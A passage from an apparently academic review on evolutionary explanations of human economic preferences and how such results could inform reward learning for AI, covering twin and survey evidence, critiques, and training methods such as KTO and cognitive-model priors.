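Preferences that others can see can also be competitive. Robson describes a class of games in which one player cares about the ratio of their own payoff to their opponent's. This player earns more than a selfish opponent, but could earn even more by being less competitive. A wish to beat opponents doesn't automatically spread through a large population, because a type's success there depends on its total payoff.

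### Evidence from surveys and games

In a 1998 survey, Sara Solnick and David Hemenway asked people whether they would rather earn $50,000 while others earned $25,000, or $100,000 while others earned $200,000. About half chose the $50,000 income. People cared most about their relative position in attractiveness and praise from a supervisor, and least about their relative position in holidays.

The income question stated what everyone earned, so respondents had nothing to infer from other people's incomes. Their answers are evidence against conscious inference as the explanation, although an inherited feeling of envy could persist even so. A higher relative income also helps a person outbid others for scarce goods, such as a house near a good school, so the answers don't show that people value rank for its own sake.

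Spending records are also hard to interpret. A household that spends more to keep up with others this year has less to spend on keeping up later, so even a strong concern with relative consumption may have little effect on saving.

A learner would also need to know what kind of comparison people make. *Cardinal Sins?* distinguishes caring about rank from caring about the gap between one's own consumption and other people's. If a richer neighbour's income doubles, a person's rank stays the same but the gap grows. The paper adds that unfavourable comparisons often matter more to people than favourable ones.

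Researchers have used laboratory games to estimate moral preferences. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (Lu, Dhanda and colleagues, 2025) reproduces results that Boris van Leeuwen and Ingela Alger obtained from 112 people in 2024. The participants played trust games, bargaining games and prisoner's dilemmas in which the second player sees the first player's move. The fitted utility function combines homo moralis with a penalty for each point a person is behind the other player (envy) or ahead (guilt). The estimates were 0.10 for k, 0.16 for envy and 0.24 for guilt.

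A k of 0.10 would not by itself produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Guilt has a larger effect. In one game, after the first player cooperated, the second could take 80 points and leave 20, or cooperate so that each got 75. Defecting gained the second player 5 points but put them 60 ahead, for a guilt penalty of 0.24 × 60 = 14.4, and half of the participants cooperated. In another game, defecting gained 45 points for a penalty of 19.2, and only 15 percent cooperated. These results support a prior that includes some concern for others, but with a small weight on the Kantian part among strangers in a laboratory.

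### Language models trained on moral utilities

Lu and colleagues also trained two versions of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, one meant to be selfish and the other to be homo moralis with k = 0.5. For each version, they generated 400 prisoner's dilemmas, calculated the best strategy from its utility function, and trained the model on answers that set out the calculation. The answers assumed that other players behaved like the average human participant. For 80 percent of the examples, they chose payoffs for which other motives, such as altruism or a dislike of inequality, would have led to a different strategy.

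They then tested the models on the games that people had played, with 50 runs of each:

| | People | Original GPT-4o | Selfish version | Moral version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates as first player | 30% | 97% | 100% | 98% |
| Cooperates after cooperation | 31% | 98% | 0% | 89% |
| Cooperates after defection | 6% | 2% | 0% | 6% |
| Offers an equal split in bargaining | 51% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
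| Accepts an unequal split | 91% | 92% | 56% | 49% |
| Estimated k | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| Estimated guilt | 0.24 | 0.61 | 0.22 | 0.44 |

The original model cooperated almost regardless of the payoffs, and telling it to be selfish or moral did not make it respond to the payoffs consistently. After training, the moral version always returned cooperation except in one game, where it did so 32 percent of the time. In that game, two cooperators got 45 each, but if one player defected against a cooperator, the defector got 90 and the cooperator got 10. If everyone defected against cooperators, each person would average 50 across the two roles, which is more than 45, so defection is also the better choice under the Kantian rule.

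The training carried over less well to bargaining. Lu and colleagues explain that a Kantian would offer an unequal split and accept any offer, but the moral version always offered an equal split and rejected about half of the unequal offers. The selfish version also departed from its target by always cooperating as first player, even when its stated beliefs made defection more profitable.

The researchers also had the models set prices as two competing firms. When the instructions implicitly encouraged collusion, all the models charged more than the competitive price, but the moral version charged the least and the original GPT-4o the most. When the instructions stressed competition, the selfish version charged the competitive price and the moral version charged less.

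*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports a more precise result for attitudes to risk. Its researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, towards two chosen risk preferences, and the model followed them closely in choices that weren't part of its training. These choices didn't require it to predict what another player would do.

Lu and colleagues' estimates also show how hard it is to recover a social utility function from choices. They trained the moral version on answers calculated with a k of 0.5 and no guilt, but the fitted values were 0.41 and 0.44. The selfish version's estimated k rose to 0.17, although its target was 0. They suggest that k is hard to identify when players expect others to act much as they do, because the selfish and moral parts of the utility function then give nearly the same value to the chosen strategy. People's average beliefs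 in these games were close to their average behaviour, so a learner estimating k from human choices could face the same difficulty and would have no known target to check its estimate against.

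## How far the models describe living people

The case for an evolutionary prior assumes that living people have the utility functions that selection favoured. For example, expecting someone alive today to have Robson and Robalino's discount rate of 5.5 percent a year means assuming that selection had time to reach that rate and that ancestral births and deaths followed the pattern in the model. It also means assuming that the trait has survived into modern conditions and that no rival explanation fits the same behaviour equally well.

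Selection brings a population close to an optimum much faster than it brings it to the exact value. Suppose a type whose discount rate is 5 percentage points from the best rate grows 1 percent more slowly per generation, and that this loss rises with the square of the error. If one individual in a thousand starts with the best rate and everyone else is 5 points away, the best type becomes the majority after about 700 generations, or 17,000 years. If everyone else is half a point away, they grow 0.01 percent more slowly, and the same change takes about 1.7 million years. Conditions would have shifted many times before then, so a parameter derived from such a model is better treated as the middle of a range.

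The ancestral conditions are also uncertain. The 5.5 percent figure depends on the fertility of one people, the Ache, and on an assumption about child deaths. Farming spread over roughly the last 10,000 years, or 400 generations. That is too short for selection to fine-tune a preference, but long enough to shift one if the advantage was large.

Robson and Robalino argue that attitudes to risk and time could have survived the move to modern wealth because they don't depend on units. Someone with a constant coefficient of relative risk aversion of 1 accepts an even chance of gaining 60 percent or losing 30 percent of what they have, whether that is a basket of roots or a pension. A discount rate in percent per year also applies to both food and money. A parameter could therefore keep its meaning, but it doesn't follow that the brain treats a pension like a food supply. Extra food once meant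 more surviving children, while extra wealth today often doesn't.

### A critique of the derivations

Vromen's *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*, published in the philosophy journal *Theoria*, critiques Robson's early papers in detail. Vromen grants that economists can use economic theory to test its own assumptions without arguing in a circle. He also grants, for the sake of argument, that the best-performing type wins. But he finds no evidence that human ancestors faced the problems in Robson's models, such as repeated choices between two gambles with unknown odds, or that they ever competed against automata with a fixed response to everything.

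Vromen also argues that Robson assumes the utility function he sets out to explain. Robson's forager already feels utility, and it can remember the running difference between two options. Vromen imagines a forager that remembers only its last outcome, so it stays with an option after a good result and switches after a bad one. If one option succeeds two thirds of the time and the other succeeds a third of the time, this forager spends only two thirds of its time on the better option, however long it lives. A utility function therefore ensures success only in a creature with enough memory to use it. Vromen concludes that Robson has explained why intelligence is useful more than where wants come from.

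His alternative comes from evolutionary psychology and from Gerd Gigerenzer's research on "fast and frugal heuristics", simple rules that use little information. On this view, selection built many specialised mechanisms, each suited to a recurring problem such as finding a mate or avoiding predators. In one well-known experiment, people who struggled with a rule of logic did much better when the same task involved catching someone who cheated on an agreement. Such mechanisms mix feeling with belief and can produce new wants during a person's life.

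Vromen also disputes Robson's claim that a utility function is easier to inherit than a fixed choice for every pair of foods. He sees no reason why innate behaviour should consist of choices between pairs, and points out that comparing utilities takes effort with every choice.

The lack of historical evidence weakens the models of why utility exists more than it weakens the demographic models, because every ancestral population had births and deaths. The specialised mechanisms are a more serious problem for a reward learner, because if they govern choice, a utility function fitted in one setting may predict little in another. The dopamine recordings from two monkeys are some evidence for a common scale of value, but that experiment used only juice rewards.

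Vromen borrows Stephen Jay Gould's term "just-so stories" for evolutionary explanations that pay too little attention to what actually happened. One reply is that the theory has made a prediction before anyone had the evidence. Robson's 1996 model implied that people should dislike shared risk more than separate risk, and the experiment with boxes and a laser found such a difference in 2024. The theory deserves some credit because the prediction was surprising and could have failed, although the small effect has other possible explanations. The threshold model's success in explaining rising pay and the hedonic treadmill is less impressive, because economists knew about both before they built the model.

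As a further test, Robson and Robalino ask whether Sweden, whose people are among the most patient in surveys, had low ancestral mortality and fertility, and whether Egypt, whose people are much less patient, had high rates of both. If a population's size is constant in the long run, higher mortality requires higher fertility and favours greater impatience. For example, with three reproductive ages and 90 percent survival per period, each adult must average 0.41 offspring per period, and a birth now is worth 1.11 births next period. With 60 percent survival, these figures rise to 0.85 and 1.67.

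### Evidence from twins and genomes

Heritability is the share of the differences between people in a population that genetic differences account for. Identical twins share all their DNA, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. If both kinds of twins have equally similar surroundings, then

heritability = 2 × (correlation between identical twins − correlation between fraternal twins)

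If the correlations are 0.40 and 0.25, genes account for 30 percent of the variation. The family environment that twins share accounts for another 10 percent, and individual experience and measurement error for the remaining 60 percent.

Kettlewell, Tymula and Yoo (2023), in *The Heritability of Economic Preferences*, combined earlier twin studies and ran an experiment with 560 pairs of Australian twins, who made choices for real money. Other researchers look for associations between a trait and common variants across the genome. Thorpe, Cupertino and colleagues (2025), in *Genome-wide association study of delay discounting identifies 11 loci*, did this with 134,935 adults, and Deng, Elsayed and colleagues (2025), in *Genome‐Wide Association Studies of Delay Discounting and Impulsive Personality Traits in Children*, with 5,548 children. The estimates of heritability are far apart:

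| Method | Risk preference | Time preference |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier twin studies combined (95% confidence interval) | 25% (20–30%) | 38% (16–59%) |
| Australian twins | 36–48% | 0% |
| Common variants in adults | 5–16% | 10% |
| Common variants in children aged 9 to 10 | – | 20% (standard error 10 points) |

The estimate of zero heritability for time preference depends on the choice model. When Kettlewell and colleagues allowed for the curvature of each person's utility function, genes explained none of the variation in discounting and the shared family environment explained 33 percent. When they left curvature out, genes explained variation in discounting instead of the family environment. A person who gets little extra utility from a larger sum has less reason to wait for it and so looks impatient. Earlier studies may therefore have measured inherited attitudes to risk rather than impatience.

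Genome-wide studies probably underestimate heritability because they miss rare variants. Twin studies can overestimate it if identical twins influence each other more than fraternal twins do. Card, Rothstein and Yi (2026), in *Heritability and social interaction in labor market outcomes*, found a case of this in American earnings. Part of a person's pay depends on which firm employs them, and the heritability of that part fell substantially when the researchers excluded twins who worked at the same firm.

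The genetic results also raise doubts about what the tests measure. Thorpe and colleagues found that variants associated with steep discounting also tend to be associated with less education (a genetic correlation of −0.57) and lower intelligence scores (−0.39), so some people who appear impatient may instead have had difficulty with the questions. Thorpe and colleagues also failed to replicate the one genetic association from their earlier, smaller study. Measures of risk-taking raise similar doubts. According to *Polygenic contributions to performance on the Balloon Analogue Risk Task*, questionnaires and laboratory tests correlate poorly and may capture different processes. In *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025) examined 358 measures and found that their stability over time varied widely, even between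 measures of the same type.

The heritability of a preference does not show whether selection produced it. Selection gave people two eyes, but genes explain almost none of the rare differences in how many eyes people have. If selection had pushed everyone firmly towards one attitude to risk, little genetic variation in that attitude should remain. The variation that twin studies find suggests that selection was weak near the optimum, that it favoured different attitudes in different places, or that several attitudes did equally well. Strongly inherited differences fit poorly with Heller and Nehama's mixture of bold and cautious people, because their model requires each lineage to keep producing both.

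### Differences within and between countries

The broadest evidence on how preferences vary comes from the Global Preference Survey, which covered 80,000 people in 76 countries that hold about 90 percent of the world's population. Falk, Becker and colleagues, who report the survey in *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (2018), chose its 12 questions by testing which best predicted behaviour in experiments with real money. The measure of patience gives 71 percent of the weight to a series of hypothetical choices between money now and money later, and 29 percent to people's ratings of their own willingness to wait.

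Preferences differ substantially between countries, but even more between people within a country. Many of the most patient populations live in Europe and the English-speaking world, and willingness to take risks is especially common in Africa and the Middle East. Women are less willing than men to take risks in almost every country. How patience changes with age, however, seems to depend on a country's level of development. This is a problem for Rogers's model, in which patience follows a single age pattern that is derived from human reproduction and hardly changes with life expectancy.

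Becker, Enke and Falk (2018), in *Ancient Origins of the Global Variation in Economic Preferences*, found that the longer ago two populations' ancestors separated, the more the populations differ, especially in risk aversion and in traits such as altruism. The pattern also appears among migrants who live in the same country, so present-day national institutions can't be the whole explanation. But it is weak evidence for selection, because parents pass on customs as well as genes, and both can diverge between populations by chance.

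Oded Galor and Ömer Özak proposed that people became more patient where crops repaid investment well. *The Cultural Geography of Choice*, which summarises newer work by Becker and colleagues on 116 countries, also links preferences to pre-industrial crop yields and to the historical stability of the climate. If farming changed patience, whether through selection or teaching, then a discount rate derived from foragers describes people as they were before that change. Falk and colleagues found that patience correlates strongly with both Protestantism and individualism. Protestantism is only about 500 years old, so its link with patience, if causal at all, is more likely to be cultural than genetic.

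National averages can also mislead a learner about individuals. According to the same summary, richer people within a country tend to be more willing to take risks, but average willingness is often lower in richer countries. A learner that used national averages to predict how willingness to take risks varies with income would often get the direction wrong for the people it served.

### Preferences that adjust to conditions

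Such variation does not by itself contradict the evolutionary models, because selection can favour preferences that respond to the environment. Biologists call this plasticity. Robson and Robalino give the example of female red squirrels in North America, which brought births forward by 18 days as a warming climate made spruce cones more plentiful.

Robson and Robalino's result about adjustable patience also holds for attitudes to risk. Suppose that good and bad generations are equally common, with these average numbers of offspring:

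| Type | Good generation | Bad generation | Long-run growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always bold | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.98 |
| Always cautious | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Bold only in good generations | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.10 |

After 20 generations, the adjustable type typically has about six times as many members as the cautious one. If individuals misread the conditions independently of one another, the adjustable type still grows faster than the others as long as its members are wrong less than about 47 percent of the time. Robson and Robalino's proof leaves out the resources needed to detect conditions, which would make adjusting less valuable.

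If they are right, the universal feature of human preferences is a rule that links conditions to preferences, and a figure such as 5.5 percent is only what the rule produces in one environment. This answers part of Vromen's criticism, since an inherited rule could still allow people's preferences to change during life. It also makes the theory harder to test. Almost any pattern of patience could count as an adjustment to something, unless the theory specifies in advance which conditions matter and when in life people respond to them. A learner needs the same information. If patience depends on the mortality people were exposed to in childhood, a person's present income may reveal little about it, but if it depends on current danger, the learner should change its estimate when the person moves somewhere safer.

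### Evidence from other animals

A bias that people share with distant primate relatives is less likely to come from schooling, money or modern culture. In 2006 Keith Chen, Venkat Lakshminarayanan and Laurie Santos reported that capuchin monkeys could trade tokens for food, and that they bought more of a food when its price fell. The monkeys then chose between two experimenters. One showed one piece of food and handed it over, while the other showed two pieces but handed over only one. The monkeys preferred the first experimenter, although both gave the same amount. The researchers interpreted this as loss aversion, with the displayed amount as the reference point, and suggested that the bias is very old.

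Alan Silberberg and colleagues offered another explanation in 2008. Removing a piece takes time, so food from the second experimenter arrived later. A dislike of delay could explain the results of their own experiments with monkeys and people without loss aversion. Even if the original interpretation is right, a shared bias could be a feature of how primates learn rather than one that benefited human ancestors.

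The chemistry of reward is much older than either species. Robson and Robalino note that fruit flies and sea snails have dopamine, and that opioid receptors go back at least 450 million years, to the first vertebrates with jaws. This supports the view that animals had some machinery for valuing outcomes long before people hunted and gathered. It is weak evidence about particular parameters, because the same chemicals serve many other functions and species with similar machinery can have very different preferences.

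### Errors that look like preferences

In an experiment published in 2024, Ryan Oprea tested his proposal that apparent attitudes to risk partly reflect how difficult the problem is. Suppose that 10 of 100 boxes contain $25 each and the rest are empty. In the lottery, a participant receives the contents of one box drawn at random. In the risk-free version, they receive one hundredth of the total in all the boxes, or $2.50 for certain. Both versions require the participant to combine the same numbers.

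People typically overvalue lotteries with a small chance of winning and undervalue those with a large chance. Oprea found much the same pattern, along with an equivalent of loss aversion, in risk-free versions of these lotteries. Attitudes to risk can't explain those mistakes, because the payments were certain. Critics argue that many participants misunderstood the instructions and treated the certain payments as lotteries, so the experiment may overstate the role of complexity.

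The result is a greater problem for theories that derive these patterns from a taste for or against risk than for those that start from limited perception. In the model by Netzer, Robson and their colleagues, for example, people make distorted choices because they misunderstand the gamble. A reward learner should therefore put such distortions in its choice model, not in the reward function.

### Genes and learned values

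Some researchers on AI alignment object to any attempt to infer values from natural selection. Genes shape the brain's reward circuits and the way it learns, and a person's values develop from experience. Once the circuits, the learning process and the experiences are known, the history of selection adds no information about that person's values. The genome is also tiny compared with the number of connections in the brain, so it can't specify most of what a person comes to care about. Someone who grew up with a dog they loved may value dogs for life even if no gene encodes the concept of a dog.

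The same argument explains why people don't want as many descendants as possible. Nobody in ancestral times had a concept of genetic fitness, so no one could be born valuing it more or less than others did, and selection couldn't favor those who valued it more. On this account, the best evidence about human values comes from watching people learn. Researchers can do this at any time, but they largely can't observe ancestral selection pressures.

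One reply is that selection did produce fairly specific wants, such as a wish to protect one's children, and that people still act on them. Contraception is weaker evidence than it seems that people have abandoned evolved goals. Foragers, for whom children are a burden, have smaller families than farmers, who use their children's labour, and people limited family size long before modern contraception. Inherited wants may always have involved a trade-off between children and other things. Learning is also biased, since animals and people form some associations almost effortlessly and others only with great difficulty, as Vromen points out in his case for specialised mechanisms.

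The objection is also weaker when applied to a reward learner. Selection adds nothing once the circuits and experiences are known, but a learner that has data only on someone's choices lacks that information. Evolutionary theory can still help predict what the circuits respond to. The predictions will be better for wants close to those circuits, such as food, warmth and company, than for wants that take years of learning, such as a career or a faith. The twin studies fit a mixed account. In Kettlewell and colleagues' summary of earlier work, individual experience and measurement error together explained 68 percent of the variation in attitudes to risk.

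### How wide the prior should be

A prior about one person has to cover both the uncertainty about the average and the differences between people. Suppose that discount rates vary between people with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points, and that evolutionary theory leaves the average itself uncertain by 2 points. The prior for an individual should then have a standard deviation of

√(6² + 2²) = 6.3 points

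A perfect theory of the average would reduce this only to 6 points. People differ more within countries than between them, so better derivations of a typical rate can do little to narrow the prior for an individual. Information about the person's age, upbringing and circumstances could narrow it more.

A learner needs more data to correct a prior that is too narrow. Suppose the prior has a mean rate of 5 percent, and a person's choices imply a rate of 15 percent with a standard error of 5 points. With normal distributions, if the prior's standard deviation is 6.3 points, the learner estimates a rate of 11.1 percent. If it is 1 point, the estimate is 5.4 percent, and the learner needs 40 times as many choices to reach 11.1 percent.

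The width of the prior should also depend on the claim. A learner can be confident that almost anyone wants food, safety and company, because biology, everyday observation and the behaviour of other animals all support this. It can be fairly confident that sensitivity to differences depends on recent experience. It should be much less sure of any number for discounting, risk aversion or morality, and should assign substantial probability to a measured preference being a mistake. Money is too recent for selection to have shaped a specific taste for it, so a few facts about a person's debts and income may be more informative about their financial choices than the entire evolutionary derivation.

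## Writing an evolutionary result into a reward model

A designer who accepts an evolutionary result about human preferences still has to decide where to put it. The result can enter a reward learner in four places: the prior over rewards, the beliefs that the learner attributes to the person, the errors in the choice model, or the spread of parameters across a population. With all four written out, Bayes' rule becomes

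P(rewards, beliefs and errors given the choices) is proportional to P(the choices given rewards, beliefs and errors) × P(rewards, beliefs and errors in this population)

A system that helps the person normally acts on the inferred rewards. It replaces the person's beliefs where it has better information, and it tries not to copy the person's errors. So it serves a trait that the designer has treated as a reward, but corrects for the same trait if the designer has treated it as a mistaken belief or an error. The population term determines how much evidence the learner needs before it infers that someone is unusual.

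### The same trait in different places

A system that manages savings would act differently in each of these cases:

| Trait | Treated as a reward | Treated as a belief | Treated as an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounting | Keeps the money within reach | Shows that the later payment is safe | Offers an account that is hard to draw on |
| Aversion to shared risk | Avoids funds that fall when everyone's do | Explains the odds of a crash | Holds the fund if its returns justify it |
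| Reference points | Arranges for income to rise every year | Corrects the person's idea of a normal income | Compares total income |
| Status | Pays for things that raise the person's rank | Says whether a neighbour's purchase is worth copying | Judges a purchase by its use to the person |

The evolutionary models differ on where discounting belongs. The demographic models make it part of utility, Sozou's model makes it a belief about whether rewards will arrive, and Dasgupta and Maskin describe an urge that causes mistakes when reward dates are certain. To allow for all three, a learner would need a broad prior for a steady discount rate, a separate estimate of how far the person trusts the payer, and an error term for choices that reverse as a reward comes close.

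The population term matters most for aversion to shared risk, because Heller and Nehama's model predicts a mixture of bold and cautious people. The learner would have to ask a person what odds they expect in order to tell whether their caution is a want or a belief.

Reference points fit best in the choice model, at least when they come from limited perception. Suppose a person who earns 50,000 dollars a year can choose between two three-year contracts. One pays 40,000, 50,000 and 60,000 dollars, and the other pays 70,000, 60,000 and 50,000. If a system scores each year by the change from the year before and counts losses double, the rising contract scores 0 and the falling one scores −20,000. It picks the rising contract, which pays 30,000 dollars less in total. Some people would knowingly make that trade, but the threshold model gives no reason to think everyone would.

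A concern for status may belong partly in the model of a person's beliefs and partly in the reward function. The part that comes from learning about the world through neighbours should fade when the person gets better information, and whatever remains is a candidate for the reward function. A system with millions of users can't raise everyone's rank, so if it tried to satisfy this remaining concern, it would spend one user's money to cancel out what it had bought for another.

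### An illustration with discount rates

The numbers in this illustration are invented. A person's choices suggest a discount rate of 25 percent a year, with a standard error of 5 points. An evolutionary prior has a mean of 5 percent. If both are normal distributions, the learner's estimate is an average weighted by precision:

estimate = (5/s² + 25/e²) / (1/s² + 1/e²)

where s is the standard deviation of the prior and e is the standard error of the data. With 25 times as many choices, the standard error falls from 5 points to 1.

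| Standard deviation of the prior | Estimate from the current choices | Estimate from 25 times as many choices |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 7.8% | 21.0% |
| 10 points | 21.0% | 24.8% |
| Flat prior | 25.0% | 25.0% |

Suppose that the person, after careful thought, would endorse a rate of only 0.5 percent. The narrow prior gives the closest estimate, but only because its mean happens to be below the rate that the choices suggest. More choices move this estimate further from the endorsed rate, from 7.8 to 21 percent, because the learner is getting better at estimating the rate that drives the person's choices, not the one the person endorses.

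The designer can change this by treating part of the impatience as an error. Suppose the learner assumes that the observed rate is the sum of a wanted rate, with the same prior of 5 ± 2 percent, and a passing urge, with a prior of 15 ± 5 points. From the current choices, it estimates a wanted rate of 5.4 percent. Even unlimited choices would raise this only to 5.7 percent, because the learner attributes most of any difference from the expected 20 percent to the urge. But these choices alone can't show that the urge is 15 points rather than 5 or 24. The designer's choice of that number largely determines what the system will do.

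### Inferring wants from inconsistent choices

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built a learner that infers rewards, beliefs and errors together. The simulated agents walk around a small town looking for a restaurant. They discount hyperbolically, with a weight of 1/(1 + kd) on anything d steps away, and their choices include random noise. The learner's hypotheses include agents that do not discount, as well as naive and sophisticated discounters like those in the gym membership example. Each restaurant has an immediate utility and a delayed one, so food can be tempting now and regretted later.

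For example, suppose k is 1, donuts bring 10 units of utility at once and −8 one step later, and a vegetarian café brings 4 at once and 4 one step later. From a starting point three steps from the donut shop and five from the café, the donuts are worth 10/4 − 8/5 = 0.9 and the café is worth 4/6 + 4/7 = 1.2, so the agent heads for the café. If the route passes the donut shop, the donuts are worth 10 − 8/2 = 6 at the door and the café, now two steps away, is worth 2.3. A naive agent then goes in for donuts, while a sophisticated agent takes a longer route from the start to avoid the shop.

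In one test, the learner observed three episodes in which an agent chose donuts twice and the café once, taking a detour around the donut shop to reach the café. It assigned a probability of 0.59 to the agent preferring the café. A learner without hyperbolic discounting inferred a preference for donuts and could explain the detour only as noise. Evans and colleagues also showed the episodes to 50 people, and 54 percent thought the agent preferred the café. The margin of error was 7 points, so this doesn't rule out an even split.

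The model treats hyperbolic discounting as part of how the agent chooses, and defines the agent's preference by undiscounted utility. A system that used the model would steer the agent past the donut shop, largely because of that definition. The priors were flat over a limited range for every parameter, and the probability rose above 0.59 when the researchers gave high noise a lower prior probability. An evolutionary prior on k could replace the flat one. The experiment can't show whether that would be an improvement, because it compares the learner's inferences with human judgements rather than with anyone's known preferences. Evans and colleagues name finding a better standard than human judgement as a priority.

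### Psychological theory as a starting point

A theory can also enter a neural network through its training data. In *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions*, Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues (2019) started from BEAST, a psychological model of choices between gambles. BEAST combines each gamble's expected value with four tendencies, such as assuming the worst outcome or treating all outcomes as equally likely. They used BEAST to predict choices in tens of thousands of invented problems and trained a network to reproduce the predictions. They then trained the network further on a small set of real choices, making very small adjustments so that it kept most of what it had learned.

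They measured the squared error in the predicted share of people who choose each gamble. On the 2015 edition of a public prediction competition, the best standard method trained only on the raw problems had an error of 0.055, BEAST itself had 0.0099, and the network with the BEAST prior had 0.0053. The competition had only 90 problems, so Bourgin and colleagues collected 242,879 choices on 13,006 problems to see how the advantage depended on the amount of data:

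| Share of the training data | Error with a random start | Error with the BEAST prior |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (about 100 problems) | 0.039 | 0.016 |
| 100% (about 10,400 problems) | 0.00947 | 0.00945 |

With the smallest amount of data, the prior reduces the typical error from about 20 percentage points to 13. With all the data, the networks with and without the prior are both typically off by just under 10 points. A good prior should help most when data is scarce, as this one does. The test used people's choices on problems the network had not seen, so the result is evidence that BEAST describes how people choose. But the network only predicts the probability of a choice. It doesn't distinguish what people want from the mistakes they make, so a system that maximized its output would reproduce every bias in BEAST.

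BEAST is not an evolutionary theory, but the method would work equally well with one. A researcher could generate choices from the threshold model of perception and compare the resulting prior with BEAST on the same 13,006 problems. An evolutionary prior would also have to compete with simpler sources. *Language Models Trained to do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice* (2024) reports that a small language model trained on arithmetic with realistic numbers predicted people's choices about risk and delay better than many traditional psychological models. If practice at realistic arithmetic is enough to produce human-like choices, a good fit by an evolutionary model is weaker evidence for its account of ancestral life.

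### Prospect theory as a training rule

Other researchers have built formulas from economic psychology directly into the training of language models. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known example, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, named after the psychologists who developed prospect theory. The theory's standard formula values a gain of x at x^0.88 and a loss of x at −2.25 × x^0.88. The usual alternative to KTO, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), trains a language model on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. KTO needs only a label for each answer, desirable or undesirable.

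Both methods compare the model in training with a fixed copy from before the training. In KTO, an answer's implied reward is

r = ln (its probability under the trained model / its probability under the copy)

so an answer that has become four times as likely has an implied reward of about 1.39. The reference point z is an estimate of the average implied reward. Training then maximizes

value = w₁ × σ(β(r − z)) for a desirable answer, and w₂ × σ(β(z − r)) for an undesirable one

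where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is an S-shaped curve, β controls how quickly it flattens, and w₁ and w₂ are weights. Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced Kahneman and Tversky's formula with this curve because the original made training numerically unstable. By default, both weights are 1, which leaves out loss aversion.

They trained a model with seven billion parameters and varied the rule, with these results in percent:

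| Training rule | School mathematics | Mixed reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 |
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| KTO without a reference point | 49.5 | 49.0 |
| KTO with a straight line in place of the S-curve | 42.0 | 6.1 |
| KTO with half weight on desirable answers | 47.0 | 30.5 |
| KTO with double weight on desirable answers | 43.0 | 45.3 |

The reference point and the S-curve both help. The version closest to human loss aversion, which gives undesirable answers twice the weight of desirable ones, scores 22 points lower on the reasoning tasks. Ethayarajh and colleagues generally recommend giving desirable answers 1 to 1.5 times the total weight of undesirable ones, though they expect that giving undesirable answers more weight would work better for preventing toxic answers. If the rule worked because it matched human psychology, the human ratio should have been a good setting.

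Their own analysis offers another explanation for the S-curve. Where the curve is nearly flat, an answer has little influence on training. With β at 0.1, a desirable answer whose implied reward is 40 below the reference point has about 7 percent of the influence of one at the reference point. Answers that far from it are often mislabelled, so the curve protects the model from bad data. This would help even if the labellers had linear utility functions.

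The curve also applies to changes in a language model's probabilities, not to a person's gains and losses, and Ethayarajh and colleagues say the formula for money almost certainly doesn't match how people perceive text. They prove that comparisons alone can't reveal an answer's value relative to a fixed reference point. Adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a question changes those values but leaves all comparisons between the answers unchanged.

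KTO's default rule also makes the majority's preferred answer relatively more likely when people disagree about two answers. A designer who had put a spread of preferences into the population term would lose it at this step, unless the system trained separate models or identified the user.

Later users have adopted KTO for practical reasons. *MR-Align* (2025) uses it to make models more factual because it works with single labels and tolerates unequal numbers of good and bad examples. Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026), in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, adapted the rule to control simulated machines. They say their weights on safe and unsafe behaviour reflect loss aversion, but they set those weights from the number of examples of each and an adjustable constant, without measuring how much anybody dislikes losses.

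### Distorted probabilities

KTO leaves out prospect theory's account of how people perceive probability. People tend to overweight extreme outcomes, so a 20 percent chance of winning the top prize of 100 dollars may feel like 30 percent, and a 60 percent chance of a middling 50 dollars may feel like 50 percent. Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025), in *Humanline*, argue that clipping, a common training technique, already contains this distortion. Clipping limits the influence of words whose probability has changed a great deal, and they prove that it is a special case of sampling words as a person with distorted perception would.

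They turned this into two changes to existing training methods. The first clips every probability ratio, typically to between 0.22 and 4.48, before the training rule uses it. The second regularly updates the reference copy of the model, so that it keeps up as the model changes. They tested whether these changes could close the gap between online training, in which the model learns from its own latest answers, and offline training, which needs fewer resources and uses answers collected in advance. In instruction following, online training had win rates 1.3 to 1.6 times as high as offline training, and the two changes closed the gap. In mathematics, a model trained with the changes could collect new answers only once every 64 steps and still reach the same accuracy of about 59 percent.

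Most of the improvement came from updating the copy. This resembles a reference point that adapts to experience, but the best interval between updates varied with the task. Updating at every step worked for instructions but made training collapse in mathematics, where updating every 12 to 24 steps worked. The success in mathematics counts against a psychological explanation, because a program can check the answers and human perception of probability doesn't affect the score. Liu and colleagues suggest that human biases may still matter there because the reasoning is in human language. They acknowledge that prospect theory may not extend to generated text, so the results are better evidence for a stable training method than for a claim about human psychology.

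### Diminishing returns to reward

Developers often train a model on several rewards at once, for instance one for being helpful and one for being harmless, and simply add them up. A very helpful answer can then make up for being dangerous. Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, borrow from economics the idea that each extra unit of a good adds less utility, and that going without is very bad. With their preferred settings, the harmlessness reward r becomes

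ln(r + 1) if r is above 0, and 2r if it is not

Suppose one answer scores 3 for helpfulness and −1 for harmlessness, and another scores 1 for each. Both sum to 2. After the transformation, the first answer scores 3 − 2 = 1 and the second scores 1 + ln 2 = 1.69, so the safer answer scores higher.

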